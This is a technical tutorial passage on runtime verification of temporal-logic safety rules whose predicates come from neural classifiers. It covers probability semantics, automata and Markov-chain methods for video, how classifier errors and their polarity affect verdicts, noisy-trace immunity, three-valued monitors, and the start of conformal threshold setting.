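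Without assuming independence, the probability of G p can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80 given the three scores. It is 0.65 if p is never false in two frames at once, because the chances of p being false in each frame (0.1, 0.2 and 0.05) then add up to 0.35. It is 0.80 if p is false in the other frames only when it is also false in the second. The range is narrow for three frames but widens quickly as the number of frames grows. The next table applies the four rules to a 60-second drive of 600 frames, first with a score of 0.95 throughout and then with one frame at 0.05.

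| Rule | All 600 scores at 0.95 | One of them at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | true | false |
| Minimum margin | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Satisfaction probability, frames independent | 0.00000000000004 | 0.000000000000002 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.9485 |

The tiny probability in the first column is correct if the assumptions hold, since p would then be false in about 30 of the 600 frames. But if all the frames show the same scene, the network may be right in all of them or wrong in all of them, and the probability of G p is then 0.95. A user cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies, so any probability they compute for a long "always" formula depends mostly on the independence assumption.

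The Boolean rule is the easiest to explain and the natural choice for an alarm, but it treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. It also cannot be used to train the network. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (2026) explains that the error signal cannot pass back to the network through the rounding step.

The minimum margin, which is the robustness of G p, keeps that difference. A predicate is true when its margin is at least zero, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022). For a learned predicate, the margin is the score minus the threshold. This works well for G p, but the car's rule, G(ped implies F[0,10] slow), mixes a score with a speed. Suppose "ped" has a score of 0.9 and the car passes at a steady 90 km/h. The implication takes the larger of −0.4 (for "not ped") and −70 (for "slow"), so the robustness is −0.4.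 A car that passes at a steady 25 km/h also gets −0.4, so the robustness doesn't reflect the difference in speed. Dividing the speed margin by 100 km/h puts the two margins on a similar scale. The slower car then gets −0.05, and the faster one still gets −0.4.

This kind of logic included probabilities before current vision models existed. Sadigh and Kapoor's *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) pointed out that many of the properties a controller must satisfy come from machine learning, so it is unrealistic to treat them as certain. Their probabilistic signal temporal logic uses Gaussian random variables to represent what the system has learned, and requires the controller to meet its rules with a guaranteed probability. They demonstrated it on quadrotors and autonomous vehicles. The requirement changes as new sensor data update the system's beliefs, whereas a rule with a fixed threshold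 on "ped" stays the same however much data the car collects.

### Computing the exact probability

Multiplying the scores works for G p, but not for a formula whose parts depend on each other across time. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) computes the exact probability for any formula that can be converted into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a trace one frame at a time. Every temporal formula on finite traces can be converted, although the automaton for a complicated formula may be very large.

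In their example rule, if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. The automaton needs three states. In "free", the previous frame imposed no restriction. In "restricted", the driver was tired or the road was blocked one frame ago, so the car must not be going fast now. Once the automaton enters "violated", it stays there. Each transition has a condition. From "restricted", for instance, the automaton moves to "violated" if the car is going fast, stays in "restricted" if the car is not going fast but the driver is tired or the road is blocked, and otherwise returns to "free".

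Because the network outputs scores instead of certain truth values, the calculation keeps a probability for each state of the automaton, rather than a single current state, and updates these probabilities at every frame.

In the first frame, the network gives "tired" 0.8, "blocked" 0.3 and "fast" 0.6. The automaton starts in "free" and stays there only if the driver is not tired and the road is not blocked, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Otherwise it moves to "restricted", with probability 0.86. In the second frame, the scores are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of "violated" is the chance that the automaton was in "restricted" times the chance that the car is fast, or 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258. The probabilities of the other two states are calculated in the same way, by adding the probabilities of the routes into each state.

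| | Free | Restricted | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After frame 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| After frame 2 | 0.022 | 0.720 | 0.258 |

If the video ends here, the rule holds with probability 0.022 + 0.720 = 0.742. This sum uses the "weak next" reading, which counts "restricted" as an acceptable place to finish. Under the "strong next" used in the charging robot's rule, only "free" would be acceptable, and the probability would fall to 0.022. The choice between weak and strong next can therefore change the result more than any plausible error in the scores.

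Manginas and colleagues prove that the number for each state equals the total probability of all traces that lead to it. Two frames with three predicates already allow 64 traces, and the count grows exponentially with trace length, but the calculation only has to store one probability per state. The car's rule needs 12 states: one for no pending pedestrian, ten for how long the car has gone without responding to a pedestrian, and one for a violation. A 60-second drive takes 600 updates of these 12 probabilities.

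The method is exact only under two independence assumptions. First, it treats predicates within a frame as independent and multiplies their probabilities. This gives wrong results when predicates exclude each other. If a figure is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, each with probability 0.5, multiplication gives a 25% chance that it is both and a 25% chance that it is neither. Second, the method treats frames as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a trace. The automaton carries the state of the formula from one frame to the next, but not whether the network is currently making a mistake.

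Splitting the calculation between modules can introduce a further error. In an example from *LTLZinc* (2025), a framework for generating temporal reasoning benchmarks, one module computes the probabilities of two conditions that share variables, and the next multiplies them as if the conditions were independent. This gives 0.0177, whereas accounting for the shared variables gives 0.03. Manginas and colleagues avoid this error by computing the probability of each transition condition as a whole.

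They compared their probabilistic method with FuzzyA, which evaluates temporal formulas with fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but as degrees of truth instead of probabilities. Both systems classified sequences of noisy images and learned their predicates only from labels on whole sequences. On the hardest pattern, with 30 frames, the probabilistic method reached 97% accuracy after 3.8 minutes of training. FuzzyA took 87 minutes and reached 50%, no better than guessing, although it reached 98% on an easier pattern of the same length. The results reflect training as much as evaluation, and the choice between probabilistic and fuzzy semantics remains open. *Time to Reason* (2026) proposes fuzzy semantics as a scalable option for the same logic.

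A second test used CAVIAR, a set of surveillance recordings in which pairs of people meet or walk together. The automaton method had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85, against 0.78 for a transformer with ten times as many parameters. But there were only three test sequences, and results varied by about 0.2 between runs. Manginas and colleagues also used the same automaton to produce the correct labels, which gave their method an advantage it would not have with human labels.

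### Turning a video into a Markov chain

A group at the University of Texas at Austin has developed another way to compute a satisfaction probability. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) began this work in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*. Their method converts the network's confidence to an accuracy, builds a probabilistic model of the video, and then checks the formula on that model.

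For the first step, they ran an object detector called Grounded-SAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped its answers by confidence. In each group they counted the share of correct answers, then fitted the curve

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (confidence − 0.56)))

The curve rises steeply, from an accuracy of about 5% at a confidence of 0.5 to about 88% at 0.6. To keep the model small, Yang and colleagues also round the result to 1 when the confidence is at least 0.64, and to 0 when it is at most 0.38. If the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 came from this detector, all three would become 1, and the probability of G p would be 1 instead of 0.684.

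Rounding can greatly change the result for a long video. At a confidence of 0.64, the curve gives 98.2% before rounding. If all 600 frames had this confidence, the probability of G p would be about 0.00002 without rounding and 1 with it. Rounding is a reasonable way to ignore small errors that mostly do not matter, but the output no longer estimates how likely the formula is to hold.

The curve also has to suit the videos being checked, and Yang and colleagues state that they assume the detector performs consistently on new data. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one main object, and the test was whether the detector named it correctly. Most dashcam frames contain no pedestrian, so a smaller share of reports at the same confidence may be correct. Sharan and colleagues calibrated their vision-language model on 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions, and made the wrong pairs by giving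 each photograph a random caption from another. Such captions are often obviously wrong, whereas the difficult case in a generated video is an event that almost matches the description, such as a cyclist who signals but does not turn. An engineer calibrating "ped" should therefore use labelled frames from the car's own camera, with the usual share of empty roads.

In the second step, the program creates, for each frame, one state for every combination of the predicates' truth values. Two predicates give four states per frame and five give 32, so a 600-frame drive with five predicates needs up to 19,200 states. The probability of moving into a state is the product of the probabilities of its truth values. In one frame of a video that Sharan and colleagues analyse, "cyclist turns" has a probability of 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" 0.9. The truth values of the other predicates are practically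 certain, so the state in which both events happen has a probability of 0.72.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. These systems assume that frames are independent, so every state in one frame leads to a given state in the next frame with the same probability. A chain could instead make "a pedestrian is in view" more likely when the previous frame had a pedestrian. Each chain represents a single recorded video, unlike the Markov chains that engineers use to model how a vehicle and its controller behave.

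Finally, Storm, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that a path through the chain satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues add a clip to the search results if this probability exceeds 0.5, and report a precision of over 90%. Storm's calculation is exact for the chain it receives. Because the chain and the automaton method assign the same probability to every trace, they give the same probability for any formula that both can express.

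The later systems pass their formulas to Storm in PCTL, a logic in which each temporal operator has its own probability bound. The car's rule has an "eventually" inside an "always", so the inner operator needs a bound too. The rule might become "whenever a pedestrian is in view, the car slows within a second with probability at least 0.9". This differs from the original requirement, and someone has to choose the bound of 0.9.

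### Searching and questioning long videos

Choi and colleagues turned this method into a search system called NSVS-TL, which adds a frame to the chain only if the detector finds something relevant to the query. They tested it on driving footage from the public Waymo and nuScenes collections and on artificial videos made by joining photographs. For queries of the form "A until B", the choice of detector had a large effect.

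| Detector | F1 on Waymo | F1 on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8x (large) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The logic was the same in every row. Using GPT-4 instead to do the temporal reasoning on the detector's output lowered F1 by 9% to 15%, much less than choosing a poor detector did. GPT-4's performance declined sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while NSVS-TL's stayed stable up to 2,400 seconds. These results are from 2024, and current language models may do better, but a program that evaluates "until" has no comparable reason to get worse with length. The artificial videos also favour the method because their consecutive frames are unrelated photographs, so the detector's errors are nearly independent, as the chain assumes. In a real drive, the same half-hidden pedestrian can cause the same error in many consecutive frames.

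*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses the satisfaction probability to choose which part of a long video to show a vision-language model. The program reads the video in short windows, extends the chain after each one and stops when the probability passes a threshold. It then adds some context before and after the segment, and the vision-language model answers the user's question from that clip. On questions about the order of events in LongVideoBench, a benchmark with videos of up to an hour, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 50.4% to 60.1%.

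An experiment with GPT-4o shows more clearly what the logic contributes. The model answered 49.6% of the questions correctly when it saw frames from the whole video, and 58.3% when it saw segments selected using the formula. When a vision-language model selected the segments without a formula, accuracy fell to 40.1%, below the whole-video result. However, question answering tests the verdict only indirectly, because a segment can be useful without matching the formula's true verdict. Segments selected using the formula led to better answers than segments marked by humans (59% against 52%), which Shah and colleagues attribute to the extra context around the event. They also note that a single missed detection can make a formula with several predicates fail, most often when an event is brief, subtle or partly hidden.

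NeuS-QA is slow because it runs the vision-language model on every predicate in every window. It took an average of 550 seconds per question, and about 16 minutes for an hour-long video. Liang and colleagues reduced the average to 42 seconds in RT-NeuS and measured the effect of each change they made.

| Version | Model calls per question | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-QA | 1,206 | 550 s | 61.9% |
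| All predicates in one call | 268 | 152 s | 61.2% |
| Skip irrelevant and repeated frames | 56 | 44 s | 60.2% |
| Return several short segments | 56 | 42 s | 67.1% |

The gain in accuracy comes entirely from the last change, which removes the uneventful stretches between relevant events so that the model answering the question receives more relevant input. The changes that speed up formula evaluation slightly reduce accuracy.

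Skipping frames also changes what the satisfaction probability means. A network that needs less compute first compares each frame with the predicates, and frames that seem irrelevant get a score of zero for every predicate. Zero means that the event is certainly absent, even though the vision-language model never processed the frame. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that later steps cannot recover a relevant frame lost this way. A search would then miss a result, and a check of a rule such as "no pedestrian is ever in the road" would count a frame with an overlooked pedestrian as certain compliance.

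Other skipped frames copy the scores of the last similar frame that the model examined. If one frame with a score of 0.9 supplies the scores for the next 19, multiplying all 20 gives 0.12 for "always", although the model scored only one of them and the rest depend on it by construction. Counting each examined frame once would give 0.9, which is correct if the frames really are copies. Liang and colleagues write that the faster system preserves "formal guarantees", but these apply to the chain the program builds, not to the events in the video.

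### Probabilities, averages and human ratings

Sharan and colleagues use the same kind of chain in NeuS-V, their system for checking AI-generated videos against prompts. It evaluates four formulas per video, covering the presence of objects, their positions, their actions and the prompt as a whole. It then replaces each formula's satisfaction probability with its rank among the probabilities for many other generated videos. A score of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the video did better than 70% of the others, not that it has a 70% chance of satisfying the formula. The final score is the average over the four formulas.

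Twenty people rated videos from four generators, each given 160 prompts. NeuS-V's scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 with the human ratings, depending on the generator, when the vision-language model saw three frames at a time. With one frame, the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.51, probably because a single image often does not show an action. For prompts with three temporal operators, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.78, but there were only 20 such prompts, so this range mostly reflects chance.

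Long and colleagues found much lower correlations on other videos: 0.26 on their own benchmark, FVBench, and between 0.15 and 0.22 on three public ones. Most of NeuS-V's scores were between 0 and 0.2, and doubling the number of frames reduced the correlation to about 0.1. They attribute this to multiplying confidences over frames, because one mistake by the vision-language model can then ruin the result. Ranking the score against a reference sample should correct for the length of the product, but only if the reference videos have about as many frames as the one under test.

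Their alternative, FVScore, gives each requirement a separate score and replaces the temporal operators with softer ones. "Always" becomes the average confidence, "eventually" the highest confidence, and "until" the lowest confidence in the first predicate before the second occurs. None of these operations assumes that frames are independent. Averaging predates FVScore, since *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) cites work on average-based robustness for controllers.

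On FVBench, which has 400 videos made from complex prompts, FVScore's correlation with human ratings of how well the video matched the prompt was 0.58. Without the last step, in which a language model discards violations that viewers would probably not notice, the correlation was 0.55. Long and colleagues used this version to test the operators. Replacing the soft operators with strict ones reduced the correlation to 0.09. Using the average for every requirement gave 0.18, so most of the benefit comes from distinguishing "always", "eventually" and "until". Even with the soft operators, using four times as many frames reduced the correlation to 0.28, partly because fast movement produced blurred frames in which the detectors failed to detect objects.

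Temporal structure also mattered less for simple prompts. On EvalCrafter, where prompts usually describe a single event, a language model that rated each video as a whole reached 0.69, close to FVScore's 0.73.

These experiments show that soft operators predict human ratings better than strict ones, but not that the average is a good way to evaluate "always". A viewer may reasonably give a video with one brief fault a high rating, but G p is false if p fails once. In the 600-frame example, a clear violation lowered the average from 0.95 to 0.9485, a drop too small to notice. The size of the drop also depends on how many frames the program examines. With ten frames, the same violation would lower the average to 0.86.

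The soft operators can also give equivalent formulas different scores. G p and "not F not p" are equivalent, and the Boolean, minimum and probability rules score them the same. With FVScore's operators, and "not" computed as one minus the score, the first three-frame example gives 0.883 for G p but 0.8 for "not F not p". A requirement's score can therefore depend on whether the language model phrases it as "the face is always hidden" or "the face is never visible".

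For a safety rule, an engineer can average the scores over a short window and then take the minimum over all windows, which tolerates brief errors without hiding a longer violation. With five-frame windows and all other scores at 0.95, a single frame at 0.05 gives a lowest average of 0.77, which still passes a threshold of 0.5. Five such frames in a row give a lowest average of 0.05 and fail, however long the drive is. But a real violation that lasts only one frame also passes, so the window has to be shorter than the shortest violation that matters.

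## How classifier errors reach the verdict

One misclassified frame can change the verdict of one formula but not another, because each operator's result is affected by some errors and not others. Cheng and colleagues sort a detector's mistakes into missed objects, ghost objects, objects with the wrong class and boxes of the wrong size. For a yes-or-no predicate such as "ped", only false positives and false negatives matter. A false positive is a ghost pedestrian or another object, such as a post, labelled as a pedestrian. A false negative, or miss, is a pedestrian whom the detector overlooks or labels as something else, such as a car. The car's network has a false positive rate a of 1% and a miss rate b of 5%.

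### Always, eventually and until

Take the formula "always not p", for instance "there is never a person in the tunnel". If the tunnel stays empty for n frames, the true verdict is "satisfied", and the perceived verdict agrees only if the network is right in every frame. With independent errors, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If one false report is enough to cause a false alarm, and the network makes false reports independently in 1% of frames, false alarms will occur in about 10% of 10-frame recordings, 45% of 60-frame recordings and 99.8% of 600-frame recordings. To keep false alarms to 5% of 600-frame recordings, the network could make only one false report in about 11,700 frames.

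When a person is in the tunnel for m of the n frames, the perceived verdict is wrong only if the network misses the person in all m frames and makes no false report in the others. The probability of this is bᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Checking "always not p" therefore rarely misses a violation but almost always raises a false alarm on a long trace.

"Eventually p" is equivalent to "not always not p", so the same probabilities apply with the verdicts exchanged. If a robot should eventually reach its charging station but never does, a single false report of arrival satisfies the formula. The probability of at least one such report over 600 frames is 99.8%, and the resulting error is a missed violation.

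| Formula | What really happens | Probability of a wrong verdict | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G not p | p never holds | 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ | false alarm |
| G not p | p holds in m frames | bᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ | missed violation |
| F p | p never holds | 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ | missed violation |
| F p | p holds in m frames | bᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ | false alarm |
| G p | p holds in every frame | 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ | false alarm |
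| G p | p fails in m frames | aᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ | missed violation |

"Until" needs a recursion. The formula p U q holds at frame i if q holds there, or if p holds there and the formula holds at frame i + 1. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that the networks report p and q at frame i, and uᵢ the probability that their reports satisfy the formula from frame i onwards. With independent errors,

uᵢ = qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) · pᵢ · uᵢ₊₁

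and u is 0 after the last frame.

Huang and colleagues' rule for robot arms contains the formula "stable U released". Suppose that learned predicates with the car network's error rates replace their simulator readings. A robot holds an object steadily for 50 frames and then releases it onto a table, where it lies still. The true verdict is "satisfied", but the perceived verdict matches it with a probability of only 21%. Of those 21 percentage points, 16 are luck, because the network falsely reports a release during the first 50 frames, which ends the obligation early. If the object instead slips at frame 30 only, the true verdict is "violated", yet the formula still passes with a probability of 14%, only slightly less than after the steady hold.

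Nested operators need extra care, because the inner formula's values at neighbouring time steps depend on many of the same frames. Suppose the car has no wheel sensor, and a second network judges "slow" from the images with a false positive rate of 1%. F[0,10] slow covers 11 frames, so for a fast car it is wrongly true at each frame with probability 1 − 0.99¹¹, or 10.5%. The car then speeds past a pedestrian whom the first network detects correctly in 20 frames. The automaton method correctly puts the chance of missing this violation at about one in 1,100, because two false reports of "slow" about a second apart can satisfy the inner formula at all 20 frames. Multiplying 10.5% by itself 20 times, as if the results at those frames were independent, gives a chance below one in 10¹⁹.

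### Polarity

An engineer can tell from the formula alone which classifier errors cause false alarms and which hide violations. A predicate has positive polarity if making it true in more frames can only help the formula hold, and negative polarity if doing so can only help the formula fail. To find the polarity, the engineer counts the negations that apply to the predicate, adding one each time it falls on the left side of an implication, since "p implies q" means "not p, or q". An even count means positive polarity and an odd count means negative. Temporal operators do not affect the count.

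| Polarity | A false positive can | A miss can |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | hide a violation | cause a false alarm |
| Negative | cause a false alarm | hide a violation |

In the car's rule, G(ped implies F[0,10] slow), "ped" has negative polarity because it is on the left of the implication, while "slow" has positive polarity. Suppose an engineer instead trains a network to recognise a clear road and writes G(not clear implies F[0,10] slow). The "not" and the implication each negate "clear", so its polarity is positive and a false "clear" can hide a violation. A 1% false positive rate therefore creates a risk of false alarms in the first rule and of missed violations in the second.

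The table holds for any error rates and any dependence between frames. If a network never detects a pedestrian who isn't there, and the wheel sensor is exact, every alarm from the car's rule is correct, no matter how many pedestrians the network misses.

In many consistency formulas, some predicates have no single polarity. For example, G(ped implies X ped) requires that a pedestrian never disappear. Because "ped" occurs on both sides of the implication, a false positive or a false negative can change the verdict from true to false or from false to true.

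### False alarms and silent misses on the road

Suppose the car is cruising at 50 km/h on an empty road. It is not slow in any frame, so one false "ped" violates the rule. Frames 0 to 589 have a complete window of ten successors, and the probability of at least one false alarm among them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹⁰, or 99.7%. This assumes that the network's reports don't affect the car's speed. If the car's controller brakes in response to false reports, some of the false alarms become needless braking instead. At a steady 15 km/h in a car park, the network makes just as many false reports, about six a minute, but the rule never fails because "slow" is always true. The false alarm rate therefore depends on the network, the formula and the driving.

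A missed pedestrian makes the left side of the implication false, and the rule then holds whatever the car does. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it means the car's response was never tested. A false alarm gives the engineer a frame to inspect, whereas a miss leaves the same record as an empty road. An engineer can estimate how many alarms are genuine by reviewing them all, but estimating how many violations the monitor missed requires labelling frames in which the network reported nothing. It also helps to print each verdict with the number of frames in which "ped" was true. If that number is zero after an hour in a city centre, the detector probably isn't working.

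Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 20 frames with complete windows and the car never slows. The violation goes undetected at those frames only if the network misses the pedestrian in all 20. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

The verdict on the whole drive can also be correct for the wrong reason. Even if the network misses this pedestrian completely, there is a 99.7% chance of at least one false alarm in the other 570 frames, so the perceived verdict is almost certainly "violated", which is correct. A test that compares only whole-drive verdicts would count this as a success. It is safer to check whether the reported violation occurs at the right frames.

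### Errors that come in groups

The figure of 10⁻²⁶ is far too low. Whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as dark clothing at night, probably hides them in the next. If one such cause affects every frame, the network misses 5% of pedestrians from start to finish and detects the others throughout, so the probability of missing the violation is 5%.

| Source of the 5% of missed frames | Probability of missing the violation |
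|---|---|
| Independent errors | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| One-fifth from pedestrians the network never detects, the rest independent | 1% |
| All from pedestrians the network never detects | 5% |

The miss rate is the same in all three rows. Pedestrians whom the network never detects account for nearly all the risk, even when they cause only a fifth of the missed frames. To estimate this risk, an engineer should count whole appearances, from when a pedestrian comes into view to when they leave it, and record the share that the network misses completely.

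For false positives, grouping has the opposite effect. Suppose the rate stays at 1%, but each false positive is followed by another half the time, so they come in runs of two frames on average. An empty drive then has about three runs instead of nearly six separate false positives, and the probability of a false alarm falls from 99.7% to 95%. Some bounds hold for any dependence between frames, but they can be much wider than these estimates.

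### Requiring three detections in a row

The usual fix is a persistence filter, which accepts a pedestrian only after the network has reported one in three consecutive frames. If errors are independent, the chance of three false positives in any three-frame window is one in a million. A drive with no pedestrians has 588 such windows, so the probability of a false alarm falls from 99.7% to about 0.06%.

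Grouped errors remove most of this benefit. If each false positive is followed by another half the time, a quarter of the runs last at least three frames. A drive then has about 0.74 such runs on average, and the probability of a false alarm is about 52%, nearly 900 times the figure for independent errors. The filter would have to require ten consecutive detections to bring that probability below 1%. Collecting them takes nearly a second, which is about all the time the car has to slow down.

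At ten frames a second, a three-frame filter also delays recognition by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Using the same frame rate as an example, Cheng and colleagues warn that even full braking may not prevent a collision if the system detects an overlooked object too late.

The filter also causes more misses. If errors are independent, it raises the probability of missing a pedestrian who is in view for half a second from 0.05⁵, about three in ten million, to 5.7%, because a single missed frame in the middle breaks the sequence. With the filter, the system will always miss a person who is in view for only two frames, or whose dark clothing hides them from the classifier in every frame.

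A monitor can avoid the extra delay if the engineer writes the filter into the formula:

G((ped and X ped and X X ped) implies F[0,10] slow)

Here the ten-frame deadline still starts at the first of the three detections. Waiting two frames to confirm the pedestrian does not delay the monitor's verdict, because it could not have reported a violation before the tenth frame. A controller that uses the filtered signal still brakes 0.2 seconds later.

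### Formulas that survive a damaged trace

Researchers in noisy runtime verification look for formulas whose verdicts stay correct whatever the error rates. The field began with unreliable communication rather than image classifiers. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) notes that data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order, and that some low-priority messages arrive days late. The paper describes such damage with four basic changes to a trace, called mutations. The last column lists camera faults that could cause each mutation in the car.

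| Mutation | Effect on the trace A B C | Similar fault in a camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter | A B B C | a repeated frame |
| Loss | A C | a dropped frame |
| Reordering | B A C | a frame that arrives late |
| Corruption | A D C | a frame that the classifier misreads |

A formula is immune to a mutation if the mutation can never change its verdict. "Eventually p" is immune to reordering, because a frame with p counts wherever it appears in the trace. It is not immune to frame loss, which may remove the only frame with p. A verdict of "true" is still trustworthy after frame loss, since losing frames cannot create a p.

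"Next p" is sensitive to stutter. It holds on a trace whose first frame lacks p and whose second has it, but fails if the first frame is repeated. The car's rule has the same weakness because F[0,10] counts frames and is shorthand for a combination of "next" operators. If the car becomes slow exactly ten frames after a pedestrian appears, one repeated frame in between delays this to the eleventh and triggers a false alarm. The three-frame filter is also vulnerable, because a camera that repeats an image twice can turn one false positive into three detections in a row. Measuring the deadline with reliable timestamps would prevent the false alarm, and discarding repeated images would stop them from defeating the filter.

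Kauffman and colleagues prove that a formula immune to one application of a mutation is immune to any number of applications. This holds because every trace counts as a possible starting point, including one that is already mutated. Almost no formula is immune to corruption. If a formula can produce more than one verdict, none of its verdicts can be trusted when states may be corrupted.

Learned predicates are still usable because a classifier error is a mild form of corruption that changes only one predicate. If the wheel sensor shows that the car is slow throughout a drive, the car's rule holds regardless of the network's output. When a network makes only one kind of error, the polarity of its predicate in the formula also makes some verdicts trustworthy.

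Ferguson and colleagues introduced EDMon, a logic for expressing and proving immunity. It adds two main kinds of operator to temporal logic. DA means that the states sent so far guarantee that A is true, whatever happens next. [μ]A means that A holds after every change that the mutation μ allows. A formula A is immune to μ if DA always implies [μ]DA, if the same implication holds with μ reversed, and if both also hold for "not A". For a verdict to be trustworthy, only the reversed implication has to hold, because the inference runs only from the trace the monitor received to the one that was sent.

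Using EDMon, Ferguson and colleagues found several mistakes in Kauffman and colleagues' theorems. According to one theorem, the verdict "true" is trustworthy under loss exactly for formulas that stay true when extra states are inserted. "Always p" is a counterexample. Inserting a state without p can make it false, but no finite part of an ongoing trace can establish it, so the verdict "true" never occurs and cannot be wrong. The negative result for corruption still holds in EDMon, where a formula immune to corruption has the same verdict on every trace.

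Ferguson and colleagues also consider a limited number of errors, which suits classifiers better. If at most l states are corrupted, observing p at least k + l times guarantees that p really occurred at least k times, and no weaker condition guarantees this. In 600 frames of empty road with independent errors, the car's network makes at most 12 false detections about 99% of the time. A rule that required 13 detections would therefore rarely respond to an empty road, but it would also miss anyone in view for only a second, because one second gives at most ten detections. An engineer could instead assume that at most two frames in any 20 are wrong. Any three detections in those 20 frames, consecutive or not, would then prove that at least one was correct. But the proof holds only if the assumption does, and a classifier has an error rate rather than a fixed maximum number of errors.

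Their logic also shows how two imperfect sources can together establish some readings with certainty. Suppose one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring readings, another may corrupt a single reading, and both deliver A, B, C, no two of which can be true at once. The first two readings must then be correct. This inference depends on the channels failing in different ways, and two networks often fail in the same way.

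### Answering "unknown"

A monitor can also return "unknown", as in the three-valued logic that Amjad and colleagues favour for systems that are still running. Benedikt Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), add that a verdict may also be inconclusive because the monitor observes only some of the system's actions and propositions.

Uncertainty about the future is unrelated to classifier errors. Kauffman and colleagues describe a four-valued version that expresses this uncertainty more finely by replacing "unknown" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the car's rule, the verdict would be "presumably false" from the moment the network reports a pedestrian until the car slows or the deadline passes, and "presumably true" while no response is due. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) removes "unknown". Its monitor estimates a Markov chain from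 the trace so far and always gives a verdict of "true" or "false", with a level of confidence. But the monitor observes the system's states exactly, so the confidence is about how the system will behave and doesn't account for misread frames.

The obvious way to add an "unknown" value to a classifier's output is to use two thresholds. Suppose "ped" is true at a score of 0.85 or more, false at 0.3 or less, and unknown in between. The scores 0.12, 0.47, 0.81 and 0.90 then give false, unknown, unknown and true. If the car slows in time, the rule holds at all four frames regardless of the unknown values. If it never slows, the rule is violated at the fourth frame; the second and third alone would leave the verdict unknown.

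If 2% of frames have unclear scores, a long, fast drive on an empty road is practically certain to include at least one, so a drive that would otherwise pass ends as "unknown". The classifier also still makes some confident mistakes. Even if the middle band catches nine out of ten false positives, the remaining rate of 0.1% produces a false alarm on 45% of empty drives.

Lost messages are easier to handle than classifier errors, because a monitor can often detect that something is missing. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), the monitor uses message numbers to determine whether a component did nothing in a given interval. It treats anything not yet determined as unknown, and a late message can resolve it. The method assumes that messages do not contradict each other. A classifier produces a score for every frame but doesn't indicate which scores are wrong.

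*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses assumptions about the system to turn some unknown verdicts into definite ones. Its monitor considers every execution that fits both the observations and the assumptions. It returns "true" if all of them satisfy the formula, "false" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. If no execution fits, it returns "out-of-model", which means an assumption must be wrong.

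In one example, event a must happen in the first 10 time units and event b must not happen in the first 20, but the monitor cannot observe b. It observes a at time 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16. Without assumptions, the verdict stays unknown. But if we assume that b never follows a within 10 time units, each a rules out b for the next 10, and the three together cover the first 20. The monitor can therefore answer "true" at time 16, although it knows the times of the second and third a only approximately.

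The same idea gives the persistence filter a more explicit justification. We treat the pedestrian as unobservable and the network's reports as the observations, and we assume that the network is never wrong for more than two frames in a row. Three consecutive positive reports then prove that a pedestrian was in view in at least one of those frames, but not in which. If the car is not slow in any of the three frames or in the next ten, it broke the rule whichever of the three frames contained the pedestrian, and the verdict is "false". If it first becomes slow nine frames after the third report, it met the deadline for a pedestrian in the second or third frame but missed it for one in the first, so the verdict is "unknown".

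If the network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing for 20 frames, the assumption fails. The monitor cannot detect this from the network's reports alone, because an empty road could produce the same reports. It would return "out-of-model" only if another source contradicted them, such as a radar that tracks a person-sized object across the lane.

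## Setting thresholds and putting guarantees on a monitor's verdicts

A predicate's threshold affects which errors the monitor makes. Lowering the threshold on "ped" makes the network miss fewer pedestrians but report more that aren't there, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

Which error to avoid depends on the predicate's polarity. In the car's rule, a missed pedestrian can hide a violation, which favours a low threshold, although false alarms then accumulate quickly on a long drive. In "the robot eventually reaches its charging station", a false report of arrival can hide a failure, which favours a high threshold. An engineer can try several thresholds on labelled recordings and keep the best, but this gives no assurance about the next drive. Conformal prediction can provide that assurance as a probability.

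### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer wants the network to detect every pedestrian frame in at least 90% of future drives. The allowed failure rate, α, is then 0.1. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect n labelled drives that played no part in training the network.
2. Give each drive one number, its nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the network did. For "ped", this can be one minus the lowest score that the network gave to any frame with a pedestrian.
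3. Sort the n numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th smallest as the limit, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

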